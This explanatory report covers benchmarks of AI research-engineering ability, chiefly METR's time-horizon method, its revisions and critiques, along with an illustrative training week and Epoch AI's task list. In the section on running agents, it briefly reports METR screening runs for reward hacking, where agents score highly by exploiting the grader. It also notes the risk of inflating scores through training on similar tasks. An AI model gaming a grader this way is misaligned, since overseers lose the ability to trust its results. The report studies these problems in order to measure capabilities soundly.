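# Long-horizon, messy-task and continual-learning benchmarks as measures of whether AI can automate research engineering

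## What does a research engineer do, and what would a test of that work have to contain?

Research engineering is the practical side of artificial intelligence (AI) research: writing code, building datasets and tests, running and debugging experiments, and analysing the results. Most of it now concerns large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A language model is a network of numerical settings, often billions of them. Training means feeding the model text in small pieces called tokens and adjusting the settings so that it better predicts the next token. The biggest training runs use thousands of specialised processors (GPUs) for weeks. AI systems now do part of this work, and researchers have built various tests to find out how much of it they can take over.

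The job is broad. In Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Tokens*, a standing job advertisement from the company that makes the Claude models, the sample projects range from making a Wikipedia dataset that models can easily consume to scaling a training job across thousands of GPUs. For *Automation of AI R&D* (research and development), Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers on behalf of the research group Epoch AI. They described a repeating loop of forming a hypothesis, designing an experiment, running it and analysing the result. One loop can start inside another, as when an engineer trying out a new idea hits a bug, has to guess at its cause, and runs experiments on the bug.

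### A week of the work

The engineer in this week is fictional, and the five days condense a month or more of work. The incidents are mostly real and come from Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), which describes how the open-source AI company trained SmolLM3, a fairly small language model, on 384 GPUs over nearly a month.

A manager reports that a model scores 75% on a test and has to reach 80%, and gives no other instructions. One of the researchers in Owen's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), the short version of the same interviews, gave this as an example of open-ended work that is common and hard to automate. The score might be low because of the training data, the model's design or a fault in the test. Engineers can check each possible cause with an ablation, a small training run that changes one thing and leaves the rest alone, but they don't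 have enough GPUs to check them all. Intuition is a poor guide to which changes will help. Adding scientific papers to the training data, for example, can make small models worse, even though they sound like ideal training text. Hugging Face's rule is to skip a change unless it would clearly help the model's intended use or improve the training itself. The task is messy because the manager has defined success only as a number, and that number may be the wrong thing to fix.

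On Tuesday the engineer settles on a new data mixture and has to connect it to training code that other people wrote. That code includes the dataloader, which feeds text to the GPUs. The team recently switched to a new dataloader that has worked in every small trial, but nobody has used it for a run of this size.

Engineers at Hugging Face saw the speed of a full training run collapse within hours of starting it. They first suspected the hardware, and were partly right, because the shared storage system was running out of room and evicting pieces of the dataset during training. They moved the data onto local disks, but the slowdowns continued and got sharper. They then reproduced the fault on a single machine, no matter which one they picked, which ruled out broken hardware. When they cut the planned length of the run from about three million steps to 32,000, the slowdowns shrank. The cause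 was the new dataloader, which built an index that grew with the number of steps, so short trials had barely shown the problem.

They replaced it with an older dataloader, and the loss (the running measure of how badly the model predicts text) became noisy. Somebody remembered a bug from a few years earlier, in which the code shuffled whole documents but left the passages within a batch in order. It was the same fault, and reshuffling the data took about an hour. An equally skilled newcomer could have found it, but probably not that quickly, because they wouldn't have learned from the earlier bug.

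Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 for two days, on roughly a trillion tokens, while its loss fell and its test scores rose. The company then compared it with saved copies of its previous model and found that SmolLM3, though nearly twice the size, was doing worse than the old model had at the same stage. The engineers traced this to a single line of code. SmolLM3 was too big for one GPU, so they had split it across pairs of GPUs, and both halves were starting from the same random numbers when each should have had its own. No error message appeared. One of Owen's interviewees said that this sort of bug, where the code runs but the results are wrong, is much harder to find than a crash, and that an AI able to find it would be "infinitely more useful".

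A second case from the same project is a bigger problem for scoring this work automatically. When the team trained SmolLM3 to hold conversations, the test scores looked fine. Then someone asked the model to talk like a pirate, and it ignored the instruction. A bug had removed the custom instructions from every training sample, and fixing it did not change the scores.

On Friday the team has to decide whether to repair the random numbers and carry on, or throw away a trillion tokens of training and start again. Many faults can be repaired mid-run, but Hugging Face restarted because the damaged model was heading for about the same quality as its predecessor at almost twice the training cost. The GPU reservation was running the whole time, and the team could not recover the computing time it had already used.

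The length of the work is harder to assign to a single day, because few of these jobs take very long by themselves. But Tuesday's dataloader caused Wednesday's collapse, and the faulty random numbers were there from the first step and noticed only days later. To connect these events, somebody had to keep track of the work across all of those days.

In August 2024, Owen's interviewees said that planning matters a great deal but takes little time, while coding and debugging take up much of their time. Those proportions have probably changed now that AI writes much of the code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on AI use inside the company, warns that as automation advances, the tasks that are hard to automate take up more of the researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

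### Epoch AI's list of tasks

We need a list of the job's parts to say which ones a test covers. Economists who study automation use O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations task by task, but it is far too coarse for AI research. The nearest occupation has tasks such as analysing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which fits nearly everything in the week above. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) attempts a finer list, with more than sixty tasks in six phases. OpenAI has since used it to sort the work its researchers hand to AI, and the middle column of the table roughly follows OpenAI's descriptions of the phases.

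| Phase | What it covers | In the example week |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Restarting the run |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Turning "get to 80%" into experiments |
| Build | Code and datasets | The data mixture and the dataloader |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving models to users | The collapse in speed |
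| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | The comparison with the older model |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Explaining the delay to the manager |

Each phase is divided into smaller parts. "Run", for instance, includes monitoring runs, keeping the hardware healthy and keeping the service to users reliable, each with its own tasks. The authors split a task whenever they thought AI would automate its pieces at very different times, and split tasks that depend on "taste" more finely because people disagree about how soon AI will have any. They also rated every task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement).

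Epoch AI built the list from existing literature and brainstorming, and calls the ratings quite subjective. It also acknowledges that AI systems might do research very differently from humans, in which case a list of human tasks would miss it. The list is most useful as a guard against what Epoch AI calls streetlighting, which means extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure. But because it breaks the work into sixty separate tasks, it leaves out the connections between them, which caused most of the trouble in the example week.

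### Why laboratories and governments want to know

Automating AI research is unusual because the systems that do the research can help to build their successors, which may then do it better still. Many forecasters expect this loop to speed up AI progress enormously, and call the result an intelligence explosion. Others point to constraints that would slow it, above all the limited supply of computing power for experiments. AI companies are openly trying to automate this research. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

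In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) describe how automating AI research could affect safety and oversight. Faster research could bring dangerous capabilities sooner along with useful ones, and safety research might or might not keep up. Human reviewers could face more AI-written code than they can check, or automation could free their time and give them better tools for checking. Companies need to know which of these is happening before they decide how much to spend on oversight, and governments need to know before they decide what companies must report or whether to require a minimum of human involvement.

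Some safety rules already depend on whether AI can do a research engineer's work. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, sets the "High" level of AI self-improvement at the point where a model has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", according to the text reproduced in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. A critic argues in *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* that nobody could measure the next level, "Critical", because OpenAI gives no working definition of the "generational" improvement in models that would count. The critic would prefer a halt when the time horizon, roughly the length of task that an AI completes half the time, passes two months. The complaint about measurement seems fair for both levels, because a company that promises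 to act when its model is as good as a research engineer needs a way to tell when that happens.

### What a test consists of

A benchmark is a reusable set of problems with a fixed procedure for scoring the answers. The benchmarks relevant here test agents, which are AI models that act over many steps, use tools such as a command line, and adapt to the result of each step. The software around the model, called the harness or scaffold, supplies the tools, manages how much of the history the model can see at once, and runs the loop of action and response. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that a test of an agent always tests the model and the harness together, so a poor score may be due to either.

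A verifier is a program that scores the finished work, often by running software tests on it. A good verifier checks the result and ignores the agent's account of it. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the verifier checks the airline's database for the reservation. Agents also vary from one attempt to the next, so testers run each task several times to see how reliably the agent succeeds. An agent that gets a task right three times in four has only about a 42% chance (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75) of getting it right three times in a row.

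Finally, the test needs a human baseline, the time or score of skilled people on the same task. Without one, it is hard to say what a score means for the job. Baselines are expensive. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, pays its human testers at least $50 an hour. Lee (2026) calculates in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that one attempt at a 160-hour task would therefore cost at least $8,000. This assumes METR could find good programmers willing to drop their other work for a month.

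Early tests of language models needed hardly any of this. MMLU, a well-known benchmark from 2020, consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to genetics. A program compares the model's answers with a key, and a mistake loses one mark and affects nothing else. Such a test can show that a model knows a good deal about machine learning, but it measures little of what the engineer did in the example week, because whoever writes the question has already done most of the engineer's work. A well-read student could explain what goes wrong when two halves of a model start from the same random numbers, but the hard part on Thursday was suspecting the random numbers when every graph looked normal.

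Agent benchmarks get much closer, since the agent has to act and deal with the consequences. But their designers tend to choose tidy tasks so that the grading is fair. By Anthropic's standard, a good task is one on which two experts would independently reach the same pass or fail verdict, and its description should make clear everything the verifier checks. This is sensible, because an agent shouldn't fail for saving its script in one folder when the verifier looks in another that nobody mentioned. Yet Monday's request would fail this standard, and so would a good share of what managers ask of engineers. Lee makes the general point that most benchmarks use tasks that are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, while in real workplaces tasks run into one another, goals shift, and people may still disagree at the end about whether the work was any good.

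A convincing test of research engineering would need three properties. It would be long, with enough connected steps that an early mistake can spoil later work. It would be messy, with unclear goals, irreversible mistakes, scarce resources and other people. It would also test continual learning, which means improving over a series of tasks without losing earlier abilities.

A benchmark can easily have one of these properties without the others. One METR task, speeding up a piece of financial software without changing what it does, takes a human programmer about eight hours, but its goal is very clear. Deciding whether to scrap a damaged training run might take only twenty minutes, but it is very messy. A series of short, well-defined bug fixes in the same codebase could test learning quite well, if the agent may keep notes from one bug to the next and the early bugs hold some lesson for the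 later ones. A test with all three properties would look much like employing the agent for several months, and it would be just as hard to judge at the end how well the agent had done.

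## How is the length of a task turned into a measure of ability?

Length is the easiest of these three properties to quantify. METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time for tasks that METR predicts the agent will complete half the time. The 80% horizon requires a higher success rate and is therefore shorter. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and METR has since added tasks and made some fixes.

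METR wanted a scale that would stay useful as models improved. The problems in a typical benchmark are all about equally hard, so weak models fail nearly all of them, strong models pass nearly all of them, and researchers then have to build a harder one. David Rein, a co-author of METR's time-horizon paper, told the podcast host Filan in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that comparing the AI of 2017 with that of 2025 meant comparing different benchmarks and judging the distance between them by eye. Measuring tasks by how long they take a human puts a three-second question and an eight-hour project on the same scale.

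The share of people who can solve a problem may be a poor measure of how hard it is for a model. Models already solve olympiad mathematics that very few people can manage, but Rein pointed out that they still fail at fairly ordinary errands. He wants to separate difficulty from expertise, and hopes that the time a task takes people who already know the field is closer to the number of steps it needs. Filan worried that this hides real differences in difficulty. People who can solve a simple differential equation may need no longer than people multiplying two-digit numbers, although the equation is plainly harder. Rein agreed that the matter is open. The best argument for using time is that it predicts failure well. Kwa and colleagues found a correlation of −0.91 between the logarithm of a task's human time and the models' average success rate on it.

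### The tasks

The first version of the test had 170 tasks from three sources. METR wrote 66 of them specifically for the test. These are the software atomic actions (SWAA), single steps that take a person between one and thirty seconds. In a typical one, the model has to pick the file most likely to contain a password from a list of four, one of which is called "credentials.txt". METR included these tasks so that it could measure old models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, which would otherwise have had no measurable horizon. GPT-2, from 2019, got 40% of them right. GPT-3 scored zero on all the longer tasks, and METR assumed that GPT-2 would have too, because it could not run in the agents' harness.

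Another 97 tasks come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a METR benchmark of software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The full benchmark has 189 tasks in 78 families of similar problems, according to *Think Fast* (2026), a paper on how models perform without written reasoning. The 97 tasks in the first version take from about a minute to about 30 hours. In one that takes a person 56 minutes, the agent is given some data files and examples of the same kind of file before and after a conversion. It has to infer the rules from the examples and write a script that applies them. Kwa and colleagues consider this roughly the length at which a task could be a small paid job by itself.

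One of the longest HCAST tasks is the eight-hour job on financial software. The program simulates how trades would have gone in the past, and the agent has to make it thirty times faster by rewriting slow parts as small GPU programs. The remaining seven tasks are from RE-Bench, METR's set of eight-hour problems in machine-learning research engineering. In one, the agent gets a language model whose table of token representations has been scrambled, and it has to recover as much of the model's performance as it can.

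Every task comes with instructions, starting materials and a verifier, and METR made sure that at least one person had completed each task from its instructions. The tasks need much less background knowledge than the average job in the middle of a real project. For example, none of them requires remembering a shuffling bug from a few years earlier.

### Timing the people

For the HCAST tasks, METR hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents while METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earned one bonus for succeeding and another for being faster than others on the same task. Of about 460 attempts, 286 succeeded and passed METR's checks. The timing alone cost over $150,000, according to a comment by Kwa on abstractapplic's (2025) post *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from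 a HCAST task contributor*.

Task lengths for the other two sources, SWAA and RE-Bench, were set differently. Starting and stopping the usual timing software takes from a few seconds to tens of seconds, which is too long to time a two-second task accurately. METR staff therefore did the SWAA tasks in a web application that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer. On RE-Bench, people had eight hours and were told to score as high as they could, so Kwa and colleagues set the length of every RE-Bench task at eight hours. They used the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours as the pass mark.

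When several people succeed at a task, its length is the geometric mean of their times. For two people, that is the square root of the two times multiplied together. If one takes an hour and the other four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. One competent person can easily take several times as long as another, and the geometric mean keeps the slowest times from dominating. METR (2026) estimates that ordinary averages would make task lengths about 25% longer.

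METR leaves failed attempts out of its task times. Some people failed because they had never used a particular tool, and others got bored or gave up early to move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. METR did not want to count any of this as difficulty. As a result, a task that most people fail and a lucky few finish in three hours is recorded as a three-hour task. Kwa and colleagues think that some of the longer tasks may be harder than their listed times suggest, which would mean the agents' horizons are too low. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that accounting for the failures raises the horizons by 28–47% and hardly changes how fast they grow. For 21 HCAST tasks with no successful timed attempt, METR's researchers estimated the length.

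### Running the agents

Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task. Most models used the same simple harness, which ran one command at a time until the model submitted its work or used up its allowance. OpenAI's o1 did poorly with this harness, so they gave it a more elaborate one, in which it proposed six possible commands at each step, scored them, and ran the best.

METR then scores each run as a pass or a fail. This is simple for the password question, but on a task with a sliding score, such as reducing a model's loss, METR has to count any score below human performance as a failure. When Kwa and colleagues gave partial credit instead, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, rose to nearly two hours, about twice its usual value. They thought this overstated the model's ability, because getting half marks on average is easier than matching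 a person half the time.

METR now also checks the runs for reward hacking, getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. The whole process takes one to two weeks or more for each model, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page of current figures.

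### From passes and fails to hours

For each agent there is now a long list of tasks, each with a human time and a success rate. METR fits a logistic curve through them, an S-shaped curve that starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones. The formula is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. The part in the inner brackets is the number of doublings between the task's length and the horizon. If the task is exactly as long as the horizon, that number is zero and p is one half, which is why h is the 50% horizon.

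Suppose an agent has a horizon of 4 hours and a β of 0.6. A 1-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is −0.6 × 2 = −1.2, and p = 1 / (1 + 0.30), or about 77%. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the exponent is +1.2, and p is about 23%.

| Human time for the task | Distance from the 4-hour horizon | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 doublings shorter | 92% |
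| 1 hour | 2 doublings shorter | 77% |
| 4 hours | none | 50% |
| 16 hours | 2 doublings longer | 23% |

To find the 80% horizon, run the formula backwards. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so β times the number of doublings has to equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, and 4 hours halved 2.31 times is about 48 minutes. An agent with the same 4-hour horizon and a β of 1.2 would have an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 48 minutes. The two agents would share a headline figure, but the second would be much more dependable on short work. (METR's own formula for the 80% horizon uses natural logarithms, so a β of 0.6 here is about 0.87 there. The predictions are the same.)

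METR chooses the values of h and β that make the recorded passes and fails most probable. It weights each task by one over the square root of the size of its family, so nine variants of one crossword puzzle together count as much as three unrelated tasks. It repeats the fit thousands of times on random resamples of the families, tasks and runs, and the spread of the results gives a confidence interval.

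Kwa and colleagues adapted this method from item response theory, the statistics behind many school and aptitude tests. In those tests, a question is hard if few people get it right, and statisticians estimate the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the people together. METR sets each task's difficulty in advance, from the time humans take, and estimates only the agent's ability. The result is therefore in hours, and adding a new model doesn't change the figures for the others. The method assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that this assumption fails between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are scarcely harder for AI. Growth in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than growth from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

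### What the number does not mean

The hours in a 4-hour horizon measure how long tasks take a person, not how long an agent can work by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look fewer things up and often write a program in one go. Running all night on a task that a person would finish in ten minutes would not lengthen an agent's horizon.

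Adding up short tasks does not make a long one. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

The 50% is also an average across tasks of that length, and the chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR looked at how OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was then measured at about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again therefore helps with some tasks and wastes money on others, and a manager can't tell from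 the horizon which are which. Tasks that take people the same time can differ a good deal in how hard they are for AI, partly because some are messier than others.

A company therefore cannot safely hand over every task shorter than the horizon. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes are damaging or hard to spot. It does not publish a 99% horizon because that would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. The task lengths are also based on how long the work takes people who are more like new hires or freelancers than staff who know the project. Experienced staff would often do the same work faster.

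Kwa and colleagues applied the method to their own human testers, who could be paid for up to eight hours on a task, and measured a horizon of about an hour and a half. They think this is artificially low because the pay encouraged people to abandon hard tasks. Still, an agent with a two-hour horizon has not necessarily overtaken a human professional.

### The trend, and its revisions

To measure progress, METR plots the horizons of the best models against their release dates. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so steady doubling appears as a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 (212 days, 95% confidence interval 171 to 249). The model's 80% horizon was only about 15 minutes, but 80% horizons had doubled at nearly the same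 rate.

Part of the improvement came from models handling mistakes better. Kwa and colleagues classified 31 failed runs of a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 of o1, which OpenAI released about a year later. In 12 of its failed runs, GPT-4 repeated an action that was not working, while o1 did this in 2. But half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too early, compared with about a quarter of GPT-4's.

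The slope is more trustworthy than any single point on the line. If the tasks happen to suit AI, every model's horizon is too long, and the whole line moves up without getting steeper. An error of a factor of two in the horizon also changes a forecast less than the same error in the doubling time. Going from o1's horizon of 39 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes about eight doublings, or 4.8 years at the 218 days per doubling that Kwa and colleagues used for this example. If the true horizon is half as long, the forecast slips by one doubling, about seven months, whereas a doubling time twice as long delays it by another 4.8 years.

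Extrapolating the full trend, they projected that AI would reach a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. Models from 2024 onwards seemed to be improving faster, but there were too few of them to be sure.

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 HCAST tasks, dropped 15 and corrected 53, often because the instructions were confusing or the scoring was easy to cheat. The total rose to 228 tasks, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had human timings for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. It then remeasured 14 models.

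| Model | 50% horizon, first version | 50% horizon, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

On the new task set, older models' measured horizons fell and newer models' rose, so the trend line got steeper. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the trend since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for the trend since 2024. For the whole period from 2019 it stayed at about 196 days, but METR reused the old figures for the earliest models instead of retesting them. The models behind the old and new trends overlap heavily but are not identical, and METR attributes the changes in their horizons mainly to the new tasks and random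 noise. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and considers the new set better overall.

In March, METR corrected the fitting procedure by removing a penalty on large values of β, which had made every curve slightly too flat. The penalty had inflated the 50% horizons of strong models. These models pass most of the available tasks, so their 50% point lies near the end of the data, and a flatter curve reaches it at a longer task length. METR (2026) reported that the correction shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, the leader at that point, had a corrected horizon of about 12 hours.

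In May 2026 METR listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. None of the tasks is longer than about 30 hours, and an agent has to fail a fair number of them before METR can estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have since updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using more open-ended tasks and tasks that they estimate would take people far longer. Newsroom America reported the update in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

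## How reliable are the time-horizon figures?

METR's measurements became less certain as the models improved. To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs shorter tasks that the agent mostly passes and longer ones that it mostly fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks behind the original figures took people eight hours or less. By then, the best models were passing most of them.

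### The ceiling

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, describes one of METR's longest tasks, listed at 23 hours 37 minutes. The programmer has to process payments from different time zones and in different currencies without recording the same payment twice, and the instructions run to 3,000 words. But only five of the 228 tasks in METR's Time Horizon 1.1 take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a web page that collects METR's results.

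Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached this ceiling in February 2026. METR first put its 50% horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered the figure to about 12 hours when it corrected its fitting procedure in March. That was still twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, released two months earlier. But Lee pointed out that METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. The model had failed so few of the long tasks that the results could not rule out a horizon of two days or more. Opus 4.6 was clearly better than its predecessors, but the apparent acceleration might have been due to chance. David Rein of METR warned at the time that people should take the words "extremely noisy" seriously.

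With so little data at the long end, the figure depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. METR showed this in its March analysis by altering Opus 4.6's record so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was better than the real one. The S-shaped curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task. When the model does fail a few, the best fit is a flatter curve, which reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR has no results on tasks of several days, which would normally correct this.

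METR also tried eleven other curves and fitting methods. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Nearly all these results fell within the published confidence intervals, mostly because the intervals are so wide. METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve and often makes the horizon uncertain by a factor of two in each direction.

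A benchmark with few tasks is also easy to game. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) counts only 14 METR tasks between one and four hours long, the range of the best models' horizons in 2025. The topics of these tasks are public, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. One commenter replied that this is a good reason to distrust the latest figure but a weak reason to doubt the exponential trend, which is based on six years of models and also appears in other sets of tasks.

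### How long do the tasks really take people?

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, disputes the human completion times. METR recruited its 140 testers mainly through its employees' professional contacts and got about three successful attempts per HCAST task. Witkin argues that nobody can generalise from three people in one social network to software engineers as a whole.

Witkin also objects that METR paid people by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly. The bonuses largely offset this. Anyone who completed a task received a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average time testers took, and the fastest person received a further bonus at the full rate. At $60 an hour and an average of four hours, completing the task earns an extra $120 and being fastest earns another $240. Taking an extra hour earns only $60, so working slowly makes sense only for someone with little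 chance of being fastest.

Witkin has a better objection, which is that the sample is small. In its March analysis, METR estimated how much error this causes. It compared people who had done the same task and found that about 80% of single timings fall within a factor of three of the task's true length. Where METR's researchers had to estimate the length, 80% of their estimates fall within a factor of four. A task with an estimated length of 8 hours could easily take 3 hours or 20.

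These errors raise the horizons of the best models rather than cancelling out. Some tasks are at the top of the list because they really are long, and others because the tester was slow or the estimate was too high, so the longest listed times are too long on average. When METR treated every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task, recent models' horizons fell by 10–15%. It also tried a method called SIMEX, which adds known amounts of noise to the task lengths, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to zero noise. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR puts little weight on the exact figure and says the true reduction could be anything from zero to 60%.

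METR calculates its confidence intervals as if the human times were exact. ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in those times throughout the calculation, from the individual tasks to the doubling time, and the confidence intervals for the horizons became 14% wider. The error would be larger if METR's testers were all unusually fast or all unusually slow. If they differed from typical professionals by as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3 in the same direction.

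The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. An error shared by all the tasks does not change the slope of the trend. Witkin's objection is therefore a strong reason not to take "12 hours" literally, but a much weaker reason to doubt that horizons double every few months.

It could still affect the trend if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers. The listed times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the rest, and horizons would have grown faster than METR's chart implies. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR did this and has asked it for the data.

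ErnestScribbler's variations also changed only the human times, not the tasks. Changing the tasks had a larger effect. When METR did so in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth.

Witkin also worries that models have seen the answers. Witkin identified 35 of the HCAST task families in the first version. Eleven contain tasks with public solutions, and another ten contain public tasks whose solutions are not public. When METR left out the 34 tasks it counts as public in the newer set, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5–10%. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

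Nearly all of that fall came from RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks, which has only five tasks in the newer version. On the task with the scrambled table of token representations, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in half its attempts and Opus 4.6 in all of them. On another, which involves training a small chat model, the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is just very good at improving a score. That seems plausible, but five tasks still added almost five hours to the model's estimated time horizon.

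### Does twice as long mean twice as hard?

METR's chart gives every doubling of the time horizon the same height. Fithian and Drew Nguyen, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether every doubling is also the same step in difficulty. They used the results of 26 models on all 228 tasks and fitted a statistical model of this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ

θ = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

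Here p is the chance of success, α is the ability of the AI, θ is the difficulty of the task and t is the time a human takes to do it. The function f converts human time into expected difficulty. In METR's method f is a straight line. Fithian and Nguyen used a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which can be steep in some places and flat in others but never goes down. The two effects at the end allow some tasks, and some families of tasks, to be harder or easier than their length suggests.

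To check whether the extra flexibility improved predictions, they fitted the model to four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had held out every family once. On all twelve of their measures, the model predicted better than the best straight-line version, in which all AIs share the same slope.

The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. The flat stretch matters most for GPT-4-era models, whose horizons were in that range. Some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals, and by this analysis, going from a 4-minute horizon to a 15-minute one was a rather small improvement. For the strongest models, the two methods give almost the same curves, so the analysis changes the latest figures less than the earlier ones.

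Repeated attempts are also less informative than they look. If an agent's eight or so runs on a task were independent, the straight-line method predicts that the agent would pass every run or fail every run on about 60% of tasks. The actual figure is 83%, so the seventh and eighth attempts add little information.

Fithian and Nguyen then left human time out of the final step and plotted only each AI's ability, α. Once rescaled, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Fithian and Nguyen's corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of the models' ability at these tasks, even though the hours on its vertical axis are less trustworthy. Fithian and Nguyen do not dispute that growth has been exponential.

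METR had also considered using a spline, but explained in January 2026 that it had kept the simpler curve partly to make the method easy to understand. That is an advantage for a chart with such a wide audience, but the simpler curve cannot show a flat stretch. Fithian and Nguyen warn that there may be other flat stretches among tasks longer than a day, where there is almost no data yet.

### Is succeeding half the time good enough?

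When METR published its figure for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, some commentators said the model had exceeded what the chart could measure. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this was true only at an arbitrary success rate of 50%. The existing tasks are still hard enough to measure the model at 80% or 95%, and Marcus considers reliability the main weakness of this kind of AI. Software engineers also oversee projects that last months or years, so even a reliable two-day horizon would cover only part of the job.

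METR's 80% horizons support Marcus on the first point. Metavert took these figures from METR's data file in October 2026. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
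| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2 but almost the same 80% horizon, and at 80% it ranks behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 50% horizon, though better known, is therefore a poor guide to choosing a model for work that nobody will check.

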